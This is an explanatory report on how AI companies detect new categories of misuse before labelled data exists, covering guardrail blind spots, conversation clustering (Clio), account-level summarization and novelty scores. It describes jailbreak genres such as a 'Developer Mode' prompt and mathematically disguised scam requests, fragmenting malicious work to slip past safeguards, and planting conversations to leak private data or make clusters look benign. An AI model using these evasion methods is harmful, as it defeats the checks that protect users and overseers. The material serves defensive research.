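# Detecting a new category of AI misuse before labeled data exists

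## What a new category of misuse is and why classifiers miss it

Companies that run AI systems screen what people ask and what the systems answer. Most of this screening is done by classifiers, which are models trained on examples of harms the company already knows about to label inputs and outputs as harmful or harmless. A new scam, or a new way around a model's refusals, has no such examples at first. In the first days and weeks, people have to notice it, work out what it is and limit the damage without a classifier trained to detect it.

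In the spring of 2026, a bank found that its AI system had received requests for help with gambling. It reported them to Sangfor Technologies, the Chinese security company that supplied the system's guardrail (a classifier that screens traffic for another model). The guardrail had let the requests through as harmless because its training data did not cover gambling.

In this report, a category of misuse is new when a company's rules or detectors do not yet cover it, however old the harm. For example, *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists gambling among 15 threats that Sangfor had to add to a guardrail between April and June.

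### How a company normally catches misuse

A company's usage policy sets out who may use its products and for what. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has divided its policy into standards for everyone, extra requirements for high-risk uses, and rules on when users must be told they are dealing with an AI. The company also commits to revising the policy as its users reveal risks it had not anticipated.

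A policy is too general to train a classifier on, so a company breaks it down into a harm taxonomy, the list of harm categories that its rules and classifiers cover. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) set out OpenAI's early list, which had five main categories (sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment) with subcategories for severity. AILuminate, a public standard from the industry consortium MLCommons, has twelve. Sangfor's list has ten and follows the content rules of the country where the product runs, so it includes subversion of state power and damage to the national reputation. These lists also depend on the available data. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) starts from the AILuminate hazards but merges some, such as weapons, into broader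 categories because there is too little public training data for separate ones.

A label is a recorded judgment about whether a conversation belongs to a category of harm. People usually label by following written instructions, and the work is slow. Markov and colleagues held regular sessions to settle ambiguous cases, rewrote the instructions afterwards, and had auditors recheck samples from each category. When the instructions were vague, annotators relied on their own judgment, and the resulting inconsistent labels interfered with the model's training.

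The classifier then learns only from the labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that developers of a traditional safety classifier curate thousands of safe and unsafe examples by hand, and that the text of the policy isn't used in training. The model infers a boundary from what the unsafe examples have in common. If the company changes the policy, it has to retrain the classifier. Most failures on new misuse happen because a rule has no effect on the classifier until someone turns it into examples.

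When a classifier is in use, its output triggers an action. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* describes detection models that flag content under the usage policy, filters that may then block the response, and more sensitive filters for people who repeatedly break the rules. Human reviewers audit these automated systems and decide edge cases, according to Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*.

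Precision and recall measure how well a classifier works. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags. Measuring either requires a test set with trustworthy labels, and precision also depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all traffic that belongs to the category. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in 0.04% of sampled prompts and threatening hate in 0.017%. At the rate for threatening hate, an annotator would have to read nearly 6,000 random prompts, on average, to find one example. A classifier with perfect recall that wrongly flagged just 1% of harmless prompts would raise about 59 false alarms for each real example, a precision below 2%.

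OpenAI had already named those categories and was looking for them. For a new category, nobody knows the base rate, and there is no test set for computing precision or recall. The cold-start period runs from the first occurrence of a new misuse until there are enough labels to train and test a classifier for it.

### Three kinds of newness

A new category of misuse can be a familiar harm in an unfamiliar form. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model past its refusals. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) splits a jailbreak into an exploit (the wording that defeats the refusal) and a payload (the harmful request itself). One popular exploit of 2023 told ChatGPT to act as though it were in a "Developer Mode" and left a blank at the end for the user's request. Prompts that share a general technique form a jailbreak genre. Sangfor encountered several genres, including requests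 rewritten in classical Chinese and requests disguised as mathematics. In one mathematical prompt, the user defined variables for a wealthy target, a fake romance and a chance of prosecution tending to zero, then asked the model to solve for the manipulation script. The harm is a romance scam, which any taxonomy would class as fraud, but the form is unfamiliar.

Evidence suggests that classifiers get worse at a moderate pace as new forms of misuse appear. Piet and colleagues collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries from February to December 2023, trained a detector on the first month's data and did not update it. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. A determined attacker would probably succeed more often, since the study covered only single-message, human-written, reusable jailbreaks and assumed that attackers were not trying to evade the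 detector.

Classifiers can also flag harmless prompts by mistake. On Sangfor's role-play test set, the guardrail caught 97.38% of the harmful prompts but also flagged 66.87% of the harmless ones, so it was in effect flagging role-play itself. The 66.87% figure overstates the error rate for everyday traffic, because the testers built the set partly from harmless conversations that the guardrail had already wrongly flagged, but it still shows that the guardrail can err toward flagging harmless role-play.

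A classifier can miss a new harm expressed in ordinary language. The gambling requests were undisguised. In one, the user asked which of two staking plans for the dice game sic bo was more scientific. The guardrail caught 42.58% of such requests in a test set that again drew on its known misses. Another category that Sangfor had not covered was false claims about territory made in small talk. One user asked whether hot pot in Chongqing now came with Korean chili paste, given that the city belonged to South Korea. On this category, the guardrail's F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale of 0 to 100, was 21.56. None of the eight open guardrails that Ming and colleagues tested on the same set reached 28, and four scored below 1.

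Language and jurisdiction explain part of that second failure. Some of the open guardrails work mainly in English, and a developer outside China has little reason to treat a mistake about Chongqing as a harm. But the guardrails also fail because they have no category for the content. Whether the hot pot question is misuse depends on a rule, and a classifier can't infer a rule from examples that don't involve it.

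A category missing from the training data does not always produce a blind spot. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) describes a classifier that was retrained without any examples of four randomly chosen risk topics and then tested on those topics. On three of the four, it did about as well as the version with full training. The paper concludes that the classifier had learned general signs of unsafe requests that carry over from topic to topic. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) gives a reason to expect blind spots when a model generates the training examples. The taxonomy then determines which examples are generated, so coverage can be no finer than the taxonomy.

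The most likely way to reconcile these findings is that transfer depends on how closely the new category resembles the old ones. A request for help with one serious crime resembles a request for help with another, even if the classifier was trained only on the first. A question about staking plans is much more like a question about household budgeting. If so, classifiers are most likely to miss categories whose harmful examples sound mundane.

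In the third kind, the harm is visible only across many conversations, and each message is harmless by any fair reading. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes coordinated search-engine spam of this kind, in which many accounts asked Claude for keywords on one topic and no single conversation broke the rules. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a larger case. The report comes from Anthropic's threat intelligence team, which investigates who misuses the company's systems, how and with what other tools, and shares what it finds. A China-based studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played the part of human matches. Over two weeks in April 2026, the team counted more than 4,700 of these personas in conversation with at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions to the model resembled those of an ordinary companion app, and neither the deception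 nor the money-making was visible in any single conversation.

A single account can produce the same effect by spreading its work over many sessions. A procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to source dual-use goods, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, for Russian defense customers. The individual requests were for price quotes, tender documents and supplier searches. In another of Anthropic's cases, an Iranian spyware developer broke projects into innocuous web-development tasks. Claude refused nine of ten openly malicious requests from this user, but Anthropic's safeguards worked less consistently against the fragments.

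These failures need different fixes, and the notation of Piet and colleagues helps show why. They treat a detector as a function *f* that maps a prompt *x* to a label *y*, 0 for benign and 1 for malicious. They let the mix of prompts, *p*(*x*), change over time but assume that the right label for each prompt, *p*(*y* | *x*), stays fixed. This assumption fits jailbreak genres well, because the old labels remain true and the classifier needs more examples of the new form. It fits a newly prohibited harm less well, because a prompt that used to be harmless may now be a violation, and a company may have to correct old labels as well as add new ones. The assumption fails for coordinated misuse, where the right label depends on a whole set of conversations and on who is behind them, so no function of a single *x* can return it. A thousand more labeled messages from the dating apps would not help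 a message-level classifier, because "harmless" was a defensible label for nearly every one.

The kinds can overlap. Tamkin and colleagues also found a network of accounts that used the same elaborate prompt to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play, which is both an unusual form and a coordinated operation.

### From first misuse to public disclosure

Seven events mark the course of a new category of misuse. Investigators can usually date the first misuse only in hindsight, if at all. The first signal is the first sign of the misuse to reach someone who can act on it. It may be a customer's complaint, as with the bank, or it may come from software that works on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts so that texts with similar meaning lie close together. A cluster is a group of conversations whose embeddings lie close together, and a novelty score measures how far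 an input lies from the data a detector was trained on. Recognition comes when a person decides that the signal belongs to no category the company already handles. Interim action means bans, blocks or restrictions imposed without waiting for a new rule or detector. The last three events are the written rule, the working detector and public disclosure.

A lag is the time between two of these events.

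| Lag | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Detection lag | First misuse | First signal |
| Recognition lag | First signal | Recognition as new |
| Interim-action lag | Recognition as new | Interim action |
| Rule lag | Recognition as new | Written rule |
| Detector lag | Written rule | Working detector |
| Disclosure lag | Interim action | Public disclosure |

Each lag has its own causes, so shortening one may not shorten the others. The detection lag depends on the base rate and on whether anyone is examining the right unit (a message, an account or a network). The recognition lag depends on human attention, because Sangfor's security team has to judge whether an odd group of conversations is a new harm, a harmless change in what customers do, or noise. Interim action requires evidence strong enough to justify cutting someone off, which a company may have for one account long before it can describe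 the category. The rule lag comes from deciding what the rule should cover. Sangfor's rule on gambling had to cover betting advice but not probability lessons, news reports or warnings about addiction.

The detector lag is the easiest for engineers to measure and shorten. Sangfor took 40 to 90 hours per threat to label data and retrain by hand, and the full cycle, including discovery and triage, took from a few days to a couple of weeks. Ming and colleagues report 16 to 24 hours with an automated system. However, they start counting when the security team confirms a threat, and they give no date for the first gambling request, so how long such requests went unblocked is unknown.

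The date a case is published is poor evidence of how quickly anyone noticed the misuse. Anthropic published the dating-app case in September 2026, about five months after the activity it measured, in a report that gathered cases from December 2025 onward. A gap like that reflects investigation, coordination with other companies and the timing of publication.

The events also need not happen in this order. The same report describes developing software for conventional weapons as a newly identified category of misuse. Anthropic's usage policy already prohibited weapons development, so the company could ban the accounts without first writing a new rule. It then added classifiers to better detect and block work on weapons and high-yield explosives.

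## Summarizing and clustering conversations to find unlisted harms

Sangfor learned of the gambling requests from a customer complaint. A company that does not want to depend on complaints has to search its own traffic for misuse it has not yet identified. Reading conversations at random would take too many people and intrude on users' privacy. Some AI companies instead have a language model summarize each conversation in a sentence or two, so that software can group similar conversations and an analyst can review the groups.

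The best-documented tool of this kind is Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin and colleagues described in December 2024. Anthropic has since renamed it Anthropic Insights.

### From conversations to clusters

Clio starts with a sample of conversations and a question to ask about each one. Tamkin and colleagues call the answer a facet. Some facets are counts, such as the number of turns. For most others, a small, cheap model reads the conversation and answers in at most two sentences. The standard question is what the user's overall request was. The model's instructions are to leave out names, places and other identifying details, but to be specific about anything harmful and to assume neither good nor bad faith.

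A second model turns each answer into an embedding of 768 numbers. Because Clio embeds the answer rather than the raw conversation, the question determines which conversations end up close together. Two requests for phishing emails would be side by side if the question were about topic, but a question about prompting style might separate them and put one next to an unrelated request that used the same elaborate template.

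An algorithm called k-means then sorts the embeddings into *k* clusters. It places *k* center points, assigns each embedding to the nearest center, moves each center to the average of its embeddings, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. This procedure tries to minimize the total squared distance Σⱼ Σ_{x ∈ Cⱼ} ‖*x* − *μ*ⱼ‖², where *μ*ⱼ is the average of the embeddings in cluster *C*ⱼ. Every conversation goes into exactly one cluster, even if it fits none of them well. The analyst chooses *k*, which can be many thousands. Anthropic keeps the values of *k* it uses secret because an attacker could use them to work out how much coordinated activity would be too small to form its own cluster.

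A larger model then names and describes each cluster. It receives 50 random summaries from inside the cluster and the 50 nearest summaries from outside it, so that the description captures what sets the cluster apart. The model is instructed to write names as specific as "Generate blog spam for gambling websites".

Thousands of clusters are too many to browse, so the model also builds a hierarchy. It proposes broader categories for groups of about 40 neighboring clusters, merges duplicate categories, assigns each cluster to a category, and renames the categories to match their contents. In the paper's cost estimate, 1,000 clusters sit under 100 broader categories and 10 top-level ones. In one public example, a quiz question about the American colonists' disputes with England went into a cluster of multiple-choice questions on history and politics, which belonged to a top-level category for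 academic work.

The analyst browses the clusters as a tree or a map, and can color the map by any facet, by growth, or by how often the safety classifiers flag each cluster. If a cluster looks suspicious, a few authorized members of the Trust and Safety team can open the conversations behind it. Anthropic did not automatically ban or restrict anyone based on a cluster.

### How accurate the clusters are

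Tamkin and colleagues tested the whole process on 19,476 synthetic conversations, which Claude wrote on 20 known topics in 15 languages. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Its accuracy fell to 84% on a second set of 19,488 conversations about 18 concerning topics, such as drug manufacturing and dangerous home medical procedures. The researchers attribute the drop partly to Claude's evasiveness on such subjects and partly to overlap between the topics.

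Finding a new harm is harder than this test. In the scored version, the researchers gave Clio the correct list of topics and measured how well it sorted its clusters into them. When Clio created the topics itself, they judged the results by eye. Most were sensible, but Clio put a large share of the geopolitics questions in a category for explaining complex topics and fixing technology problems.

The topics were also far more common than most misuse, each making up about 5% of the test data on average. At the rate OpenAI found for threatening hate, 100,000 conversations would contain only about 17 examples. The cost estimate assumes clusters of 100 conversations, so those 17 would probably end up in a cluster about something else.

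Staff also checked the individual steps by hand and judged 96% of 200 conversation summaries accurate. Most errors came from long conversations on several subjects, where the summary left out some requests but tended to keep the more harmful ones. About 3% of conversations did not clearly belong in their assigned cluster. Among clusters of conversations that safety tools had already flagged, 96% had accurate titles, and the inaccurate ones were usually too generic about the type of harm. This is a more serious problem for a new category than for a known one, because an analyst skimming the titles would see only a familiar harm.

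The method is cheap. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81 at 2024 prices, including $45 for the small model to read them. They assumed that each conversation was about 1,000 tokens (the chunks of text that a model processes) long, so long sessions with a coding agent would cost more.

### What Anthropic found with Clio

The search-engine spam network mentioned earlier came to light in late September 2024. Tamkin and colleagues report that its accounts used similar prompt structures and that Anthropic removed them after an investigation. Another group of accounts was reselling access to Claude. Several networks varied their wording enough to get past a search for matching text, but Clio still grouped their requests because they meant much the same thing.

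Anthropic also uses Clio when it expects trouble but can't predict what kind. In October 2024 it released a version of Claude that could operate a desktop computer. Anthropic used Claude to find conversations that involved this feature, and the safety team ran Clio on a large sample of them. The team used the results to refine its safeguards and act against some accounts, though Tamkin and colleagues don't describe the harms the team found.

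Before the 2024 US general election, Claude checked whether each conversation related to US politics or voting, and Clio clustered those that did. Most clusters were benign, such as explanations of the political system. A few led to further runs and limited manual review. Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material.

These cases are good evidence that Clio can find activity that conversation-level detectors miss, but weaker evidence that it can find a harm Anthropic's policy has not anticipated. Anthropic already had a rule against every harm that the paper names in these cases.

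Clio can also show where existing classifiers fail. A model scored each of 500,000 sampled conversations for concern, from 1 (completely benign) to 5 (needing immediate review). Tamkin and colleagues then compared each cluster's average score with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, so each measure accounts for about half of the variation in the other.

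The useful clusters are those whose concern score and flag rate disagree. A high concern score with a low flag rate suggests missed harm. For example, the classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. The reverse suggests false alarms, such as flags on résumé advice and on the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. Averaging over a cluster helps because one disagreement may be noise, but hundreds in the same direction on the same subject probably reflect a gap in the classifier.

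This comparison treats the model's concern score as the truth. The score closely matched human rankings on 200 conversations (rank correlation 0.84), but safety tools had already flagged half of those. A harm that sounds mundane would probably get both a low score and a low flag rate. The request to compare staking plans for sic bo could easily fall among the harmless clusters on both measures.

### Privacy protections and the exception for safety work

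Ordinary Clio runs have four layers of privacy protection. The model omits private details when it summarizes a conversation and again when it describes a cluster. Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or too few accounts. A model then reads the remaining descriptions and removes any that still contain private information. In tests, private information appeared in about 10% of raw conversations, about 1.5% of the summaries, and none of the cluster descriptions from a sample of 5,000 conversations.

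The minimum cluster size can hide new misuse. A new scam may begin with one account or a handful, and the threshold would delete its cluster before anyone saw it. Anthropic therefore drops both the minimum size and the final audit for safety runs, and can link the results back to individual accounts. Only a small number of authorized staff can see these results.

The privacy results for ordinary runs therefore don't apply to safety runs, where users depend mainly on access controls for privacy. *CanaryBench* (2026), which tests how often private details leak into cluster summaries, recommends treating these summaries as sensitive, with access controls, audit logs and retention policies.

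Even the full set of privacy layers can fail against a deliberate attack. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) ran a local copy of Clio on 1,000 public chats plus synthetic medical conversations. They planted conversations designed to join a target's cluster and get the target's diagnosis included in the cluster's description. With Claude models in the pipeline, and knowing only the target's age, gender and one symptom, they identified the disease in 39% of cases, compared with 22% for guessing from the same facts.

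The attack succeeded less often in larger samples. When the attackers knew five symptoms, they could extract the disease from about 26% of targets among 1,000 chats but only 2% among 100,000. The few extractions that still succeeded were always correct.

Anthropic and the researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) reports that a team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from published clusters and failed. Anthropic considers planted conversations possible but far too difficult for the reward, since an outsider would not know the research question or the sampling dates in advance. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers and their acquaintances could know a study's design, and that the audit did not cover such an attacker.

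One version of the attack produced cluster descriptions that looked benign to human and automated inspectors. A scammer might try something similar to keep an analyst from looking more closely at a cluster.

A mathematical guarantee would give stronger protection. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) built *Urania*, a clustering tool at Google that satisfies differential privacy. A method *M* has this property if, for any two data sets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one record and any set of outputs *S*, P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · P[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ. When ε and δ are small, adding or removing one record barely changes what the tool is likely to produce. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM image generation and editing?* (2026) applies Urania to requests for Google's Nano Banana image model. The analysts could not look at individual images or conversations.

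Such a guarantee works well for statistics about common uses but poorly for detecting a new misuse in its first days, because the method is designed to hide anything that depends on a few records.

### Summarizing one account at a time

Clio looks for patterns across many users. When the harm lies in what one account does over time, Anthropic uses hierarchical summarization. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues developed this method for the computer-use launch and describe it in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (2025). A request to click a button on a website could come from someone testing the site or from a click farm that defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. It's impossible to tell which from a single request, but it might be possible from a long series of them.

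In the first stage, a model summarizes each interaction, meaning one prompt and Claude's response. An interaction can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens and include images. Its summary is a few hundred tokens long and records what the user wanted, any real-world outcome and details such as the language. In the second stage, the model receives hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report breaks down the types of use, analyzes possible harms and cites representative interactions.

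The model also uses written definitions and examples to assign a harm level, and that level determines what people review. A reviewer reads the report first. If it seems to show a violation, the reviewer opens the cited interactions and a random sample of others.

The instructions list known harms but also require the model to flag clearly harmful use outside the list. This worked at least once, when the system flagged attempts to buy precursors and components for explosives, which the list had not explicitly included. This is a more direct example of finding an unlisted harm than any in the Clio paper, but it was a fairly easy one, since almost any safety-trained model would recognize explosives as dangerous.

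Staff tested the first stage by comparing summaries with the original interactions, which came from real use and from internal testers posing as attackers. They rated 96% of the summaries at least "mostly" accurate and 98% at least "mostly" complete.

The second stage matters more for harms that appear only in aggregate, but there is less evidence that it works. Sumers and colleagues call the reports highly reliable. They measured precision and recall against reviewers' decisions but published no figures. Reviewers opened the interactions only when a report suggested a violation, so they would tend to overlook harms the reports missed.

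Apart from activity by known testers, the most harmful behavior the team found was a small amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. The team planned to extend the method to cyberattacks and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

Anthropic has since used account summaries to study misuse it had already caught. For an analysis published in 2026, it summarized each of 832 accounts it had banned for cyber-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026. It then updated its classifiers to detect the highest-risk actors. Automated safeguards and investigators had made the initial discoveries, and the summaries helped extend detection from those cases.

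### Letting a model name the categories

With Clio, a person still has to notice that a cluster doesn't fit any existing category. In *Seeing the Unseen*, Wu, Guo and Mi (2026) tried to automate more of that work. They studied posts promoting illegal goods and services on Twitter and in search results, so their findings may not transfer fully to conversations with an AI system.

They first clustered embeddings of the posts' words and sentences with DBSCAN, an algorithm that groups closely packed points. The clusters were too coarse to use. One combined hacking, counterfeit goods and fraud, and another combined surrogacy, gambling and pornography. Clio may avoid some of this because it embeds a model's short summary of each request, which removes much of the wording that unrelated posts share.

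Wu and colleagues then built a two-stage pipeline. In the first stage, Mistral, a small open model, read each post and wrote a short name for the illegal activity, guided by a few examples in its prompt. One version of the prompt listed the known categories and allowed the model to add new ones, while the other gave no list. In the second stage, a model grouped all the names by underlying activity and wrote a title and summary for each group.

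Without the list, the first stage produced 2,909 different names. The second stage merged these into a set that included eight categories absent from the earlier studies, such as usury, illegal immigration and software piracy. With the list, the model produced 197 names and only two new categories.

The authors read the merged groups themselves and judged the eight categories coherent and relevant to real moderation work. They report no independent ratings and no count of how many posts each new category contained. The categories were new only relative to a list of 12 that the authors had assembled from two previous studies. Usury, for example, is an old offense. But a company's taxonomy can have similar gaps, so the exercise is still a reasonable model of the problem.

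The difference between the two prompts is probably the more useful result. A model given the existing taxonomy tends to file unfamiliar material under familiar headings. A company looking for new harms could first have the model name them without the taxonomy, then compare those names with it. But the open prompt asks for the illegal activity in every post, so on ordinary traffic a model might invent offenses for harmless conversations.

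### Why a cluster is only a lead

Anthropic ran into the same weakness in 2026, when it let research groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, design their own studies with Clio. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations. The researchers wrote the questions and saw only aggregate results.

Anthropic warned that when a question requires a judgment about every conversation, Claude will make one even if the conversation doesn't support it. Asked about users' attitudes to running, it might label someone as disliking running because they asked for book recommendations. Likewise, if asked what went wrong in each conversation, it will report problems in ordinary ones. Anthropic advises adding a "nothing notable" option or using a separate classifier to select conversations before clustering them.

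The wording of a question can mislead in less obvious ways. The researchers first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats that they could read. According to Anthropic, some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on real Claude traffic, where casual and creative use is less common. The company withheld all the results of one Oxford question because it strongly suspected that poor phrasing had distorted them. Such errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the underlying conversations in these studies. Safety staff can catch them more easily because they can open the conversations behind a suspicious cluster.

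Cluster descriptions also tend to exaggerate. Clio's instructions slightly favor names that clearly describe harmful behavior, which makes real harms easier to spot but also makes some ordinary clusters look worse than they are. Legal guidance, for example, may become "uncredentialed legal advice". The 3% error rate from the original tests is weak evidence against this problem, because those tests covered questions about a conversation's topic, not judgments about behavior or emotion.

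Cluster size is a poor measure of how common a harm is. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters. One activity may be split among several clusters, and a small activity may share a cluster with something else. About 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover more than one topic, yet each conversation goes into a single cluster. Anthropic recommends measuring prevalence with a classifier that has fixed categories, but a company can build one only after it knows what to count.

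Even so, research on ordinary use can produce leads. Some clusters in the outside studies described prohibited activity, and Anthropic passed the aggregate data to its Safeguards team for review. The company published most of these clusters, withholding only those that described how users got around its safeguards.

Failing to find a harm through clustering is weak evidence that the harm is absent. Tamkin and colleagues write that Clio cannot prove the absence of a behavior and is not useful for rare patterns, such as a single example of extreme misuse. Dropping the minimum cluster size for safety runs does not solve this, because k-means still assigns an isolated conversation to a cluster, usually with more common ones that resemble it. To find a case that rare, a company needs a method that rates each input separately, such as a novelty score.

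## Scoring traffic for novelty and comparing groups

Anomaly detection finds unusual data without a description of what to look for, so a company can use it before it has any labeled examples of a new misuse. Some methods give each conversation a novelty score. Others compare two groups of conversations and look for behavior that is much more common in one of them. Both produce a list of leads for reviewers, which is more useful the shorter it is and the closer the misuse is to the top.

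### Distance to the nearest training examples

Sangfor's guardrail uses a simple novelty score. Ming and colleagues turn each conversation *x* into an embedding *φ*(*x*) with a general-purpose model and find the *k* training examples closest to it. The score is the average distance to those neighbors:

*s*(*x*) = (1/*k*) Σ_{*x*′ ∈ NNₖ(*x*)} (1 − cos(*φ*(*x*), *φ*(*x*′)))

NNₖ(*x*) is the set of the *k* training examples nearest to *x*, with *k* = 10. The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. A conversation whose average cosine with its ten nearest neighbors is 0.9 therefore scores 0.1.

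The system scores every training example against the rest of the training data and sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of those scores. It clusters live conversations that score above the threshold and sends a cluster to the security team for review once it has at least 30 members. It recalculates the threshold after each update, so a category that the guardrail has learned no longer counts as novel.

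Ming and colleagues argue that requests like the gambling ones sound ordinary but are far in meaning from anything in the training data, so this score should catch them. That is plausible, but they don't test the score on its own or report how many of Sangfor's 15 threats it found. They write that such gaps are found mainly through customers.

### Distance from the average

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, measure distance from the center of the training data instead. They developed their guardrail with Transurban, a toll-road operator whose customer-service assistant runs on a language model. AdaptiveGuard is a small classifier that labels prompts as safe or unsafe. For each prompt it also produces *f*(*x*), a list of numbers taken from its second-to-last layer. The novelty score is the Mahalanobis distance from *f*(*x*) to the average safe prompt or the average unsafe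 prompt, whichever is smaller:

*d*_c(*x*) = √((*f*(*x*) − *μ*_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f*(*x*) − *μ*_c))

Here *μ*_c is the average for class *c*, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which measures how much prompts normally vary in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to differences in directions where prompts vary more. A gap of 3 units counts as 3 where the standard deviation is 1, but as 1 where it is 3.

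This adjustment can matter a lot. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) compared Mahalanobis distance with ordinary straight-line distance on 10,000 safe and 2,000 toxic texts. The AUROC, which is the probability that a random toxic text scores higher than a random safe one, was 0.733 for straight-line distance and 0.944 for Mahalanobis distance.

Yang and colleagues tested AdaptiveGuard's novelty score on 954 ordinary prompts and 1,050 jailbreaks they made by applying ten known techniques to unsafe prompts. With the threshold at the 99th percentile of the training data, precision was 96.8% and recall was 95.5%. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either one is low, was 96.1.

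The test was easier than live traffic in several ways. About half of the prompts were jailbreaks. AdaptiveGuard had also trained on 17,176 other jailbreaks as examples of unusual input. Some of the ten techniques, including Base64 encoding, a Caesar cipher and translation into Zulu, produce text that looks nothing like everyday English. The ordinary training prompts were all under 100 characters, so a long role-play template may have stood out partly because of its length.

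Ming and colleagues later ran AdaptiveGuard on six of Sangfor's new threats. In this test, the novelty score determined whether the classifier received any new training. The table compares the classifier's final F1 with the F1 from flagging every case in the same test set. The second figure can be calculated from the numbers of harmful and harmless cases.

| New threat | Did the novelty score detect it? | AdaptiveGuard's F1 | F1 from flagging everything |
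|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play framing | Yes | 94.49 | 79.67 |
| Classical Chinese | Yes | 93.59 | 69.83 |
| Mathematical disguise | Yes | 92.52 | 62.43 |
| Gambling | Yes | 86.35 | 64.15 |
| Dangerous safety advice | No | 70.05 | 82.05 |
| False territorial claims | No | 18.80 | 69.38 |

AdaptiveGuard did well on the three jailbreak genres but never adapted to two of the three new harms, because it scored their inputs as ordinary. One example of dangerous safety advice reads like any other household tip but recommends switching on an exhaust fan during a gas leak, which could ignite the gas. The F1 of 70.05 is lower than flagging every input would score, and it is based on only 128 harmful and 56 harmless cases.

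These scores measure the classifier after any update, so they are not directly comparable with the 96.1, which measured the novelty score. They also overstate AdaptiveGuard's performance on the four threats it responded to, because Ming and colleagues trained it on all the examples of those threats, even though it had marked only 20–60% of them as unusual.

Part of the problem may be that AdaptiveGuard measures distance inside a classifier trained to separate safe from unsafe prompts. Ganguly and colleagues cite earlier research in which training for a specific task broke up the natural clusters in a model's embeddings and made unusual inputs that fell between the pieces harder to detect. Sangfor's general-purpose embeddings may preserve more information about topic. But a question about hot pot in Chongqing will probably still lie close to other questions about hot pot, whatever it implies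 about who governs the city.

### Whether harmful text looks unusual

Ganguly and colleagues are optimistic about novelty scores. They argue that a company should model safe use and treat large departures from it as potential threats, because attacks have to deviate from normal language to work. Their detector, T3, learns from about 40,000 safe prompts and no harmful ones. It uses three embedding models to measure where each new text falls relative to the nearest safe prompts, then estimates how unusual that position is.

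T3's results vary widely between test sets. When set to catch 95% of the harmful text in each, it also flagged 2.0% of safe text for OffensEval (offensive posts), 16–17% for AdvBench (harmful requests), and 59–67% for HarmBench (a more varied set).

The low figure probably makes T3 look better at recognizing harm than it is. The harmful examples came from each benchmark, but the safe ones came from the researchers' own collection of chatbot instructions. OffensEval consists of tweets, so a detector could score well on it just by distinguishing tweets from instructions. This wouldn't work on HarmBench, where the harmful examples are also instructions.

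A jailbreak method called HILL rewrites harmful demands as innocent-looking questions from a student. T3 caught 95% of these while flagging 4.4% of safe prompts. But it did little better than chance at separating the preferred and rejected replies in a dataset from Anthropic, where the two replies could differ by a single word and even the "safe" ones contained profanity. Ganguly and colleagues conclude that the approach works only when safe and harmful text occupy separate regions.

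A new misuse could fall on either side of that line, and a company can't know which in advance. Also, if the company uses its own past traffic as the model of normal use, any misuse already in that traffic counts as normal.

A company can look for new jailbreaks by testing what a prompt does instead of how it looks, which Piet and colleagues call active monitoring. Their system starts with prompts that produced harmful answers, separates the suspected exploit from the request, and attaches the exploit to several other questions known to be harmful. If the model answers those too, the exploit is probably a reusable jailbreak. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, this method missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, compared with 2.0% for a fixed classifier. However, it was better than their continually retrained classifier at finding some kinds of attack absent from the training data.

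Active monitoring can find a new form of a known harm, but it depends on a judge that recognizes harmful answers. If the judge has no rule against betting advice, the gambling requests will never enter the test.

### What a 1% threshold means for a million conversations

Suppose a company handles 1,000,000 conversations a day and 10 of them belong to a new category of misuse. A threshold that flags 1% of traffic produces about 10,000 flags a day. Even if all 10 cases are among them, precision is only 0.1%. At one minute per conversation, reviewers would need about 167 hours to read each day's flags.

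The general formula is:

precision = *rπ* / (*rπ* + *f*(1 − *π*))

where *π* is the base rate, *r* is recall and *f* is the false-alarm rate. In this example *π* is 0.00001. For half of the flags to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.001%, a thousand times lower than the 1% threshold allows, with every case still caught.

AdaptiveGuard's precision and recall imply about 33 false alarms among the 954 ordinary prompts in its test, or 3.5%. At that rate, the million conversations would produce nearly 35,000 false alarms a day, and the same detector's F1 score would fall from 96.1 to less than 0.1.

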